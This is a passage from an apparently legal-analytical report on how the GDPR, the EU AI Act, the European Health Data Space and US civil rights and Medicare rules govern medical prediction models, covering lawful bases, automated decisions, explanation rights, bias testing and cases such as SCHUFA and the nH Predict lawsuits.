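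Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had built some themselves, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Patients at poorer, independent hospitals are therefore more likely to encounter an untested model. Those hospitals also have a lighter legal duty, because OCR makes allowance for size and resources.

Between the two surveys, the use of predictive models grew fastest in billing, by 25 percentage points, and scheduling, by 16. Section 92.210 mostly does not cover these uses. In the 2023 data, 79% of the hospitals with predictive models had obtained at least some of them from the company that supplied their electronic health records. After 28 December, developers will no longer have to provide model cards for models from these companies.

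## When the GDPR allows a medical prediction to be made

Section 92.210 applies to tools that a hospital already uses, but the GDPR applies as soon as a developer collects patient records to build a model. It treats building the model and using it as separate activities that each need their own permission. Most of the past patients whose records train a model gain nothing from it, while a score directly affects the care of the patient it describes.

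### Two conditions for using health data

Article 6 of the GDPR sets the first condition, which applies to all personal data. The controller must have one of six grounds: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interests that the person's own interests do not override. Public authorities cannot use legitimate interests as a ground for their official tasks, so the public hospital in Lyon would normally rely on its public task when it scores patients. The company in Massachusetts would probably rely on legitimate interests if it used the same records to develop its next product.

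The second condition is in Article 9, which forbids the use of special category data, including health data, unless an exception applies. The GDPR's preamble counts "disease risk" as health data, so a heart attack risk score is health data even if a program calculated it from someone's age and purchases. In case C-667/21 (2023), the EU Court of Justice confirmed that a controller relying on the exception for health care also needs a ground under Article 6. The case concerned a German medical service that assesses sick employees for health insurers and had assessed a member of its own staff.

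Five of the exceptions in Article 9(2) matter for prediction.

| Exception | Training a model | Scoring a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent (a) | Possible, but impractical for old records | Possible if she can refuse without losing care |
| Substantial public interest (g) | Only under a specific law | Only under a specific law |
| Health care and its management (h) | Doubtful, unless a hospital is improving its own service | The usual exception for tools that clinicians use in treatment |
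| Public health (i) | Only under a specific law | Only under a specific law, for instance in an epidemic |
| Research and statistics (j) | The best fit | Rarely, outside a study |

Explicit consent gives patients the most control, but it is poorly suited to prediction. A developer can rarely contact everyone in a ten-year-old database. Patients can withdraw consent at any time, and consent is invalid if they had no real choice, which is a reasonable worry when the hospital treating them asks for it. Relying on consent can also bias the model. Suppose a city has 8,000 patients from the majority and 2,000 from an ethnic minority, and 90% of the majority but only 60% of the minority agree to the use of their records. The developer gets 7,200 records from the majority and 1,200 from the minority, so the minority's share of the training data falls from 20% to about 14%.

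Ordinary treatment relies on the health care exception instead. As Cacace (2026) explains, this exception allows a health service to use a patient's data without her consent, provided that someone bound by professional secrecy is responsible. It covers preventive medicine, diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services. It plainly applies to a doctor who enters a patient's results into a heart-risk calculator. It is less clear whether it applies to a health authority that scores everyone in its database, including people who have not seen a doctor for years. Its application to training an algorithm on past patients' data is even less clear, because those patients' own care does not depend on the training.

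The research exception fits training better. The preamble describes research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. The developer must protect the data, for instance by replacing names with codes, and an EU or national law must allow the research. Member states may add conditions for health data. France, for example, requires researchers either to follow standard methods published by its data protection authority or to ask the authority for permission. Once the hospital uses the model to decide which patients get a nurse, it is no longer doing research and needs another exception.

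A hospital can rely on the public health or substantial public interest exception only if a law authorises the use and protects the people concerned, however useful its model is. According to the preamble, the public health exception should not let employers, insurers or banks use the data for their own purposes.

Apart from explicit consent, all five exceptions cover only what is necessary for the purpose, and Article 5 separately forbids controllers from using more data than they need. If a model predicts equally well without postcodes, the hospital should leave them out, which may also remove a proxy for ethnicity.

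If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a hospital that buys the model may not be able to use it lawfully. In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, advised organisations to check, before using a model, whether its developer had trained it lawfully. The hospital's use may be unlawful if patients' data remain in the model, but need not be if nobody can extract personal data from it.

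### Data that reveal health or ethnicity indirectly

The Court of Justice has interpreted special category data broadly. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required certain officials and heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published parts of these declarations online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. The Court held that the publication fell under Article 9 because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from the name, even though a name is not special category data in itself.

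The Court applied the same approach to health in Lindenapotheke (C-21/23), decided in October 2024. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and customers' orders included their names, delivery addresses and the products they wanted. The Court classified the orders as health data because a probable link between the customer and the medicine was sufficient. It did not matter that a customer might be buying for a relative, so that an order did not prove who was ill.

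These rulings change little for hospitals, whose records are already health data. They matter more to insurers and app developers that predict illness from data on shopping, sleep or location. These companies cannot avoid Article 9 by arguing that they never asked anyone about their health.

The rulings are harder to apply to ethnicity. A patient's need for a Romani interpreter is strong evidence of her likely origin, but her postcode may be only weak evidence. If any correlation were enough, almost all data would be special category data, and the Court has not said how strong the link must be. A hospital that deliberately estimates patients' ethnicity from their surnames is much more clearly covered than one that uses postcodes to calculate travel times. This makes it harder to estimate ethnicity to test a model for bias, a use for which the AI Act now has its own rule in Article 4a.

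### When coded records stop being personal data

Developers often receive pseudonymised records, in which a code replaces each patient's name while the hospital keeps the key. The Court of Justice's September 2025 judgment in EDPS v SRB (C-413/23 P) determines whether the GDPR still applies to the developer.

The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, each marked with a code that only the Board could match to a name. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, objected that the Board had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

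The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If a recipient has no reasonable means of identifying the people, the data may fall outside the law for that recipient. But the Board could identify them, and its duty to tell them about recipients arose when it collected the comments. It therefore had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case arose under the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

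If the Lyon hospital sends coded records to a developer, it still needs a ground, an exception and a notice to patients. The developer may have no GDPR duties to the patients if it cannot identify them. This is hard to show for detailed medical histories, because a rare diagnosis and the dates of two hospital stays may be enough to identify one person. An insurer with its own claims files could identify that person more easily than a small start-up could.

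This could weaken protection against bias. The GDPR does not require a developer outside its scope to process the data fairly or assess the risks, even though the developer chooses the label. The hospital would have to set those requirements in its contract, as the Ohio hospital has to do under Section 1557.

### The COVID-19 risk scores in Friuli Venezia Giulia

The best-known GDPR decisions on medical prediction come from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, and concern the three public health bodies of Friuli Venezia Giulia, a region in the north-east. During the pandemic, these bodies ran an algorithm on their patient records to classify patients by their risk of complications if they caught COVID-19, so that suitable tests and treatment could be identified in good time. The Garante investigated after a doctor reported the practice, according to *Data protection enforcement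 in the healthcare* (2023), a review by the law firm Portolano Cavallo.

The health bodies argued that predicting illness was part of normal care and so fell under the health care exception. The Garante disagreed. Van Quathem's *Italian Garante Fines Three Hospitals Over Their Use of AI* quotes its view that such prediction is "additional and autonomous" to standard care and prevention, and therefore requires the patient's explicit consent, which the bodies had not obtained.

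The decisions date from 15 December 2022. The Garante explains in its annual report, *Relazione 2022*, that the health bodies had no valid exception under Article 9, had not told patients about the purpose and method of the scoring, and had not carried out the impact assessment that Article 35 requires. It ordered each body to delete the data it had produced and fined each €55,000. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, ranks the fine on one of them, Friuli Occidentale, 668th out of 3,042. It is unclear whether any of the three appealed.

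The regional government had asked for the scoring and specified how to do it, but the Garante did not accept this as an excuse. As controllers, the health bodies had to check for themselves whether the request was lawful. Italy's Court of Cassation ruled similarly in March 2025. According to the Garante's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), the court held that a health body must use all its powers to protect the data it controls, and that regional rules do not relieve it of responsibility. The Garante cites the ruling in connection with electronic patient files.

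The Garante had dealt with a larger but less intrusive project in February 2022. Italy's health ministry was developing a national model of future health needs and asked seven regions and the province of Bolzano for data. The regions and the province ran algorithms on the health records of everyone in their care, with sex and broad age groups among the variables, and sent the ministry the totals. An emergency law of 2020 had given the task of prediction to the ministry alone, so the Garante found that the regions and the province had no legal basis for taking part. They had also not carried out an impact assessment. The Garante issued eight reprimands but no fines, because the records were pseudonymised and the ministry received only aggregate figures.

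The Garante's reasoning in the Friuli cases is open to question. The health care exception expressly mentions preventive medicine, and finding the patients most at risk from a virus can fairly be described as that. Van Quathem calls the interpretation restrictive and warns that it could affect a wide range of health technology if other countries adopt it. On the other hand, the health bodies scored people who had not come to them for treatment and did not know they were being scored. Giving notice and carrying out an impact assessment would have taken little effort, and the failure to do either would have given the authority a sound case without its narrow reading of the exception.

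Requiring consent would also have made the programme less medically useful, because people who do not answer letters from the health service would have gone without a score, and they may include some of those most in need of help. A hospital in Ohio could have done the same scoring without asking for consent, since US health privacy rules generally allow it as part of running health care.

In its report on 2025, the Garante still holds the view it set out in an opinion of March 2020, that classifying patients by risk from health service records needs an express law. The 2020 law requires a ministerial decree to set the limits, which the ministry had still not issued at the time of the report. Until it does, the ministry may only build preliminary models of chronic disease from data that do not directly identify patients, and the Garante has repeatedly reminded the regions of this.

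None of the breaches the Garante found in Friuli concerned unequal results, such as the algorithm missing more high-risk patients in one group than in another. Its orders would have been the same if the algorithm had been perfectly fair.

### Does the GDPR forbid a biased prediction?

Article 5 requires controllers to process personal data fairly and keep them accurate. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Lawyers disagree about whether these provisions together create a duty to prevent bias.

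Good authority supports such a duty. Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on data protection by design, fairness includes non-discrimination, and controllers should regularly check their algorithms for bias. Under Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, controllers that profile people should use sound statistical methods and prevent "discriminatory effects". In December 2019, Italy's highest administrative court relied on that recital to recognise a principle of algorithmic non-discrimination, in a case about software that assigned teachers to schools. The Garante has since applied the principle when examining a public tender for health care AI systems.

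The Dutch data protection authority went furthest when, in December 2021, it fined the Dutch tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of childcare benefits. One indicator in the system the administration used to select applications for extra checks was whether the applicant was Dutch. The authority found this discriminatory and therefore unfair under Article 5. The case did not involve health, but the system was a risk model much like those hospitals use.

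Sanità Digitale's *Garante privacy disponibile il decalogo sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale* describes the ten rules for health AI that the Garante issued in 2023. In them, the authority also warns that inaccurate or incomplete data can have discriminatory effects on people's health, and gives as an example the US care-management score that used cost as a proxy for need.

The accuracy principle fits that example only if the score is judged by the purpose it was used for. Article 5 judges accuracy this way, so the Garante's reading is reasonable. The score predicted cost well, so it was accurate data for a company forecasting spending. But if a hospital recorded the same number as a measure of illness, it was inaccurate for every patient whose spending was held down by poor access to care.

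Those who doubt that the GDPR creates a usable duty point out that it does not define fairness. Suppose a model flags 80 of every 100 patients who need care in one ethnic group and 60 of every 100 in another. The GDPR has no rule for deciding whether a gap of 20 percentage points is too large, whether good calibration would excuse it, or what reasons might justify it. Under the equality directives' test for indirect discrimination, a court can at least compare the groups and examine any justification for the gap.

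The accuracy principle is also limited, because authorities usually apply it to a wrong fact about one person. In 2022, the Garante fined the Lazio region €100,000 after a health body relied on outdated records and invited a dead woman to a cancer screening, as Portolano Cavallo recounts. Low sensitivity for one group, by contrast, is a property of the model, and each patient's score may still be correctly calculated from correct inputs.

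Recital 71 also offers limited protection. A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself. This one accompanies Article 22, on fully automated decisions, and its list of grounds includes ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The Court of Justice described the recital's safeguards as obligations in a 2023 case about credit scores, but it was discussing fully automated decisions.

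The impact assessment comes closest to a practical duty. European guidelines list criteria that indicate high risk, and processing that meets two of them normally requires an assessment. The Garante found that the Friuli scoring clearly met the criteria for sensitive data and vulnerable people, and could also meet those for large scale and new technology. Most hospital models would also meet at least the first two. The controller must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, assess the risks to people's rights and set out how it will reduce them. If the risk remains high, the controller must consult the data protection authority before processing starts.

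The GDPR's preamble lists discrimination first among the harms that processing can cause. A hospital's assessment of a cost-based score would therefore be incomplete if it did not consider whether some groups receive less care than they need. However, the regulation does not require the hospital to use a particular statistical test or publish the result, so a patient may never see it.

These provisions require a hospital to look for bias and respond to what it finds, but they do not specify how much inequality is unlawful. An authority could act confidently against a hospital that had never considered the question, or that used ethnicity in a plainly unjustified way, as the Dutch tax administration used nationality. It would have more trouble acting against a hospital that measured a gap but kept the model and recorded its reasons.

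The EU equality directives do not cover discrimination by age or disability in health care, but the fairness principle could still help patients who face it, because the GDPR protects any patient whose data a hospital uses. A German patient whose age or disability made a triage score less reliable could complain to a data protection authority even if she had no claim under national equality law. No authority appears to have decided such a case about a medical model.

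### Training and testing under the European Health Data Space

Developers who want health data from several EU countries currently have to deal with each country's rules and each hospital's lawyers. Regulation 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space, is meant to give them a common way to get access. It distinguishes primary use of health data, for the patient's own treatment, from secondary use for purposes such as research and policy.

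Article 53 of the regulation expressly includes the training, testing and evaluation of algorithms among the permitted secondary uses, as part of scientific research related to health. The research must serve public health or the quality and safety of care, and companies can apply as well as universities. The process works as follows:

1. The developer applies to a health data access body, a public office in a member state, and explains which data it needs and why.
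2. If the office approves the purpose, it issues a permit, and hospitals and other holders must supply the data.
3. The developer works on the data inside a secure computer system. The data are anonymous if that is enough for the purpose and pseudonymised if it is not.
4. It may take out only results that contain no personal data, and it must not try to identify anyone.

In a doctoral thesis on the regulation, Nigro Di Gregorio describes these as adding to the GDPR's protection. The regulation meets much of what Article 9 requires, but the developer still needs a ground under Article 6, usually a public task or legitimate interests. To take a trained model out of the secure system, a company will probably have to show that nobody can recover patient records from the model.

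The regulation also forbids using the data to make decisions that harm a person, to raise someone's insurance premium or to advertise to them. It does not authorise a hospital to score its patients. Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR still determine whether a hospital may do so.

Access to larger and more varied data should make it easier to discover that a model trained in one country fails in another. But the data will still lack information that hospitals never recorded, such as ethnic origin in France. The regulation also gives patients a right to opt out of secondary use of their data. If people from some groups opt out more often, the data will under-represent them, as can happen with data collected by consent.

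The regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025, but its rules on secondary use apply only from 26 March 2029. They will not cover genetic data or data on the social and economic factors that affect health until March 2031. The social and economic data are among the most useful for explaining why a model works badly for a group. Until the rules apply, developers depend on the research exception and national law.

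### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which also covers cookies, data sharing and, in a separate proposal, the AI Act. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission presented the package as a way to save businesses €5 billion by 2029.

Four of the proposed changes concern medical models, besides one to Article 22:

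- The definition of personal data would state that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the people concerned, in line with EDPS v SRB.
- Legitimate interests would expressly become a possible ground for developing and operating AI.
- A new exception in Article 9 would cover special category data that remain in an AI system or its training data although the developer tried to keep them out.
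- The EU would have common lists of the activities that do and do not need an impact assessment.

Member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They rejected the first change. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council would keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. But the governments want to make personal data easier to use for training AI. Rudl argues in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the Council's position often comes at the expense of data protection. In *AI* (2026), the Austrian privacy group noyb condemns "massive loopholes for AI". Helen McEntee, the Irish minister whose government chaired the talks, said the agreement would maintain high standards for privacy, as quoted in The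 Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

The proposed AI exception would help hospitals less than this dispute suggests. The Commission wrote it for health data that end up in a training set by accident, such as a remark about someone's illness in text copied from the internet. A medical model uses health data on purpose, so its developer would still need one of the existing exceptions. A public hospital also could not rely on legitimate interests for its official tasks. The exception would mainly benefit companies that train general-purpose language models, including models that hospitals buy.

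The Council must now negotiate a final text with the European Parliament. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates members on privacy. In early December 2026 none of the proposed GDPR changes is law, so a hospital must assess its models under the existing text.

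## Automated decisions, human review and the right to an explanation

A hospital with a lawful ground for scoring its patients may still be barred from letting the score decide what happens to them. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes without real human involvement, and Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of such decisions. US civil rights law contains neither rule, but it holds a hospital responsible for discrimination whether a doctor or a program made the decision.

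### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In practice this is a ban, because the controller must comply even if nobody objects.

The ban covers a medical model only if the model makes a decision about the patient, rather than providing information for someone else's decision. The decision must also be made without real human involvement and have a legal or similarly significant effect. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result, so a clerk who confirms every score does not count as human involvement. Refusing an insurance claim has a legal effect, and the guidelines list decisions about access to health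 services among those with a similarly significant effect.

Article 22(2) permits automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if an EU or national law authorises them, or if she has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must let her ask for a human to intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include safeguards of its own.

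Article 22(4) is stricter, and it affects almost every medical model. If the decision uses special category data, such as health data, the controller needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. The health care exception in Article 9, which hospitals rely on for ordinary treatment, is not enough. It can therefore be unlawful for a hospital to let software act on a score by itself, even if a doctor could lawfully consider the same score.

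The public hospital in Lyon would face this problem if its software enrolled every patient above the threshold in the nursing programme and excluded the rest. French law lets public bodies take some fully automated decisions about individuals, but not on the basis of health data. The hospital would probably need either each patient's explicit consent or a staff member who actually makes the decision.

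### SCHUFA and the scores that others follow

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender turned down an applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and it argued that the lender had made the decision.

In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not because it did not know how the score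 worked.

Extending the reasoning in SCHUFA to clinical scores would matter a great deal, because a human nearly always takes the last step in medicine. Without SCHUFA, a hospital might try to avoid Article 22 by having a nurse click "accept" on every recommendation. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly, and a low triage score can do more harm than a refused loan.

On the other side, SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas a hospital is normally the controller of both the score and the decision. The patient knows whom to ask, so the gap that concerned the Court is smaller. A doctor can also examine the patient and has a professional duty to use independent judgement. The strongest practical objection is that if ordinary clinical scores counted as automated decisions, Article 22(4) would require hospitals to have explicit consent or a specific law for each of them, which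 an emergency department could hardly manage.

SCHUFA remains relevant despite that objection, but it should be read carefully. Its reasoning applies much better to a score that determines who gets a scarce service than to one that helps a doctor reach a diagnosis. Whether Article 22 applies also depends on how staff use the score, so the same software could be covered in one hospital but not in another. The Court does not appear to have ruled on a clinical score yet.

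### Four medical tools under Article 22

Suppose a program warns doctors that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor examines the patient and may ignore the warning, so the alert falls outside Article 22. Article 22 is harder to apply to patients for whom the program raises no alarm. If nurses then check these patients less often, the program effectively decides who gets no early attention, but a patient would struggle to identify a decision to challenge.

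A triage score is closer to the credit score in SCHUFA. Suppose an emergency department uses one to set the order in which doctors see patients, and nurses change it for only 2% of patients. The nurses may be assessing each patient and agreeing with a good score, or they may be merely confirming it. A data protection authority would want to know whether they assess the patient before seeing the score, how long they take, and whether managers question those who change it. If the nurses merely confirm the score, the hospital needs a specific law that authorises the practice. It could not rely on consent, because a patient in an emergency has no real choice.

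Suppose a health authority's software invites every woman aged 50 to 69 to breast screening, with no human involved. An invitation that she can decline hardly affects her, but leaving her out might have a real effect, especially if she cannot book a test without an invitation. Age and sex are not special category data, so Article 22(4) does not apply and an ordinary national screening law would be enough. If the authority switched to a model that used family history and past illnesses, a decision to leave someone out could require a law that met the stricter standard in Article 22(4).

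Article 22 clearly applies when an insurer's software rejects a physiotherapy claim and nobody reads the file. The insurer could argue that the decision is necessary to carry out the insurance contract, but because the decision uses health data, the insurer would also need explicit consent or a suitable law. Germany has such a law, which lets insurers approve claims automatically but allows automatic refusals only where the software applies binding rules on treatment fees. The patient can then demand that a human review the refusal.

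### How often clinicians overrule a model

In the Texas pilot of Medicare's prior-authorisation software, clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the software had not approved. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) studied an early warning system for sepsis at five US hospitals over two years. Doctors and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. In both settings, clinicians did more than approve the software's output.

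A reviewer who often overrules a model may still miss its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested classifications, some deliberately wrong, that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% and 46% correctly, respectively.

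*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is more directly relevant to discrimination. It reports an experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients described in an online survey, sometimes with the help of a model. Some of the models were deliberately biased, for instance to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without a model, and a biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding pictures that showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model barely helped, since accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

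Clinicians in a survey cannot examine the patient or ask a colleague, so they may do better on a ward. The study also tested only one simple kind of explanation and used older technology than hospitals can buy today. Even so, the experiment undermines the assumption behind Article 22 that a competent reviewer protects the patient. The doctors' discretion in the care-management programme also did little to help Black patients. A hospital can satisfy Article 22 by adding a conscientious reviewer and still have a biased process.

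### What a patient can find out

Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person who is subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for her. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check, and she wanted to know why.

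The Court held that the controller must explain to a person the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and in terms they can understand, so handing over a complicated formula is not enough. One acceptable method is to tell them how far different data would have changed the outcome. For example, an insurer might tell a patient that it would have approved her physiotherapy if her file had contained a second doctor's referral.

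The controller cannot refuse access simply by calling the model a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the patient's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access that would endanger a trade secret, but the Court ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A hospital therefore needs a contract requiring its vendor to supply enough information for an explanation.

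A patient whose doctor made the decision has a weaker claim under Article 15, because the duty to explain an algorithm's logic is certain only for decisions covered by Article 22. French law partly fills this gap. Since 2021, health professionals who use a medical device based on machine learning have had to make sure the patient knows about its use and any interpretation it produced.

Article 86 of the AI Act goes further by covering decisions in which a human took part. If a deployer relies on a high-risk system for a decision that seriously affects someone, and she believes the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

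However, Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes emergency triage and public bodies' decisions on who is eligible for health services. It does not include a sepsis alert that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. For private health insurance, the list covers setting premiums and assessing a customer's risk but does not mention individual claims, so the patient who was refused physiotherapy would have to rely on the GDPR.

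It is also unclear when patients can start using Article 86. A regulation amending the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the agreed text postponed certain duties for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so a patient could argue that it already applies. A deployer could answer that Article 86 depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, which were postponed.

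### Why one explanation rarely reveals a group disparity

A Black patient who did not qualify for care management under the cost-based score might receive an accurate explanation that her medical costs last year were low and that she would have qualified with higher costs. A white patient with the same record would get the same explanation. Neither could tell from it that the score was biased because Black patients had lower medical costs on average than equally ill white patients.

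The problem also arises in models that do not involve cost. In the earlier example, a model flags 80 of every 100 patients who need care in one ethnic group and 60 of every 100 in another. A patient missed in the second group could learn from an explanation why the model missed her, but not that it misses only 20 of every 100 such patients in the first group, compared with 40 in her own. To find that out, she would need the scores, later health records and ethnic origin of a large number of patients, and Article 15 gives her access only to her own data.

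An explanation reveals much more when the protected characteristic is an input. With the 2009 kidney equation, a laboratory could have told a patient that his score was too high to qualify for transplant waiting time only because it had recorded him as Black. That answer would have shown that the same rule applied to every Black patient. An explanation that cited postcode could also arouse suspicion, but the patient would still have to show who lives in each district.

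Patients can learn more by pooling their explanations. A patient group that collected several hundred, along with its members' ethnic origin, might find a pattern, but people who join such a group may not be typical of the hospital's patients. If the hospital refused to explain its scores at all, a court could take that into account under Meister.

### The proposed amendment to Article 22

The Digital Omnibus amendment to Article 22 has not become law. The European Commission's version would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which a controller may make them. It would also let a controller treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would stop being a ban with limited exceptions and that human intervention could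 become a formality.

The member states' governments rejected the new structure but accepted the point about contracts. Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". The compromise also adds a recital under which a contract can justify an automated decision even if the decision could be made another way. In the European Parliament, a joint draft report in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament's talks paused after a split in its largest political group. As White explains,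 final negotiations cannot begin until the Parliament agrees on a position.

The governments' version would change little for hospitals. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the separate condition for special category data. An insurer with a valid contract would still need explicit consent or a suitable law before its software could refuse a claim on the basis of health data.

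A less prominent change to access requests could matter more for discrimination. The Commission wants to let controllers refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A hospital might try to use this rule against a patient gathering evidence for an equality claim, and EDRi warns that limits on access would weaken a tool for uncovering discrimination. The June draft focuses instead on whether the person has an abusive intention, such as harming the controller or offering to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. Looking for evidence of bias would not normally fit that description.

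### Human review and coverage decisions in the United States

Section 1557 applies whether or not a human makes the final decision, so the argument over SCHUFA does not arise under it. A hospital in Ohio is responsible for discrimination through a sepsis alert, a triage score or a fully automatic refusal, and the duties in section 92.210 cover all patient care decision support tools. This avoids giving hospitals an incentive to add a token reviewer. But Section 1557 does not entitle patients to a human decision or an explanation of a score. Under US health privacy law, a patient can usually obtain the records her hospital used to make decisions about her, which may include the score but need not include the formula.

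Patients have stronger rights when an insurer refuses to pay, and the rules for Medicare Advantage come closest to Article 22. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits with public money. In April 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the part of HHS that runs Medicare, issued a rule that has governed the plans' coverage decisions since January 2024. A plan must consider the individual patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A doctor or other professional with relevant expertise must review the case before the plan refuses care as medically unnecessary. The plan must also give the patient specific reasons for the refusal and a chance to appeal.

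CMS applied the rule to algorithms in guidance from February 2024. Plans may use software to help with coverage decisions, but they may not base a refusal on a large dataset instead of the patient's own circumstances. For example, if a program predicts that a patient will need 17 days in a nursing home, the plan cannot stop paying on day 17 for that reason alone. Someone must first reassess her condition and find that she no longer meets Medicare's criteria. CMS later proposed a separate requirement that plans use AI equitably, but left it out of the final rule issued in April 2025.

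One improvement of the CMS rule over Article 22 is that a Medicare Advantage plan must show that its decision rested on the patient's own case, in addition to having a competent reviewer. A European insurer can take its software outside Article 22's ban by adding the reviewer alone. Some states, including California, have gone further with their own laws on insurers' algorithms.

The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a naviHealth program that compares a patient with past patients in a database to estimate how long she will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, owned naviHealth. The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. One member, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after 19 days of therapy, and his family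 then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for it until he died about a year later.

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, because patients won more than nine in ten of their appeals. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and more than 180 reversals, and we wouldn't know how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the reversal rate is weak evidence of the program's overall accuracy. Together, though, the two rates suggest that many patients with good cases never appealed.

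UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict only guides staff and families and does not make coverage decisions. But the news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told naviHealth employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If that is accurate, the employees had little freedom to depart from the program's predictions, and there would be a strong case for applying SCHUFA to such a practice in the EU.

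In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the families continue with two contract claims, since UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. He did not decide whether the program was inaccurate or whether staff followed it blindly, and both questions appear to remain open in December 2026. Members of Humana, another insurer, brought a similar case over nH Predict in Kentucky in December 2023.

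The families in both lawsuits complain that the program ignored patients' individual needs, not that it discriminated by race or disability. But a court in a US lawsuit can order an insurer to hand over predictions and decisions for thousands of members, which an Article 15 request cannot do. With data on race or disability, an expert could test whether those records show more errors for some groups than for others. A claimant can get the records this way only if she has a claim the court will hear, and federal law now offers her almost no claim for unintended racial effects.

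## Collecting race and ethnicity data to test for bias

An expert in the nH Predict lawsuits could compare the program's errors by race only if the insurers knew each member's race. American hospitals usually record race, though often inaccurately. Many European hospitals don't record ethnic origin, and the GDPR makes it hard for them to start. Since 27 July 2026, a new article in the AI Act has given them a legal basis, under strict conditions, for using such data to look for bias.

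### Race in American medical records

HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information, lets a hospital use its patients' records to assess and improve the quality of its care without asking their permission. Checking whether a risk score works as well for Black patients as for white patients fits that purpose. The hospital may also hire a company to do the analysis, under a contract that protects the data. HIPAA does not give race more protection than other information in the record.

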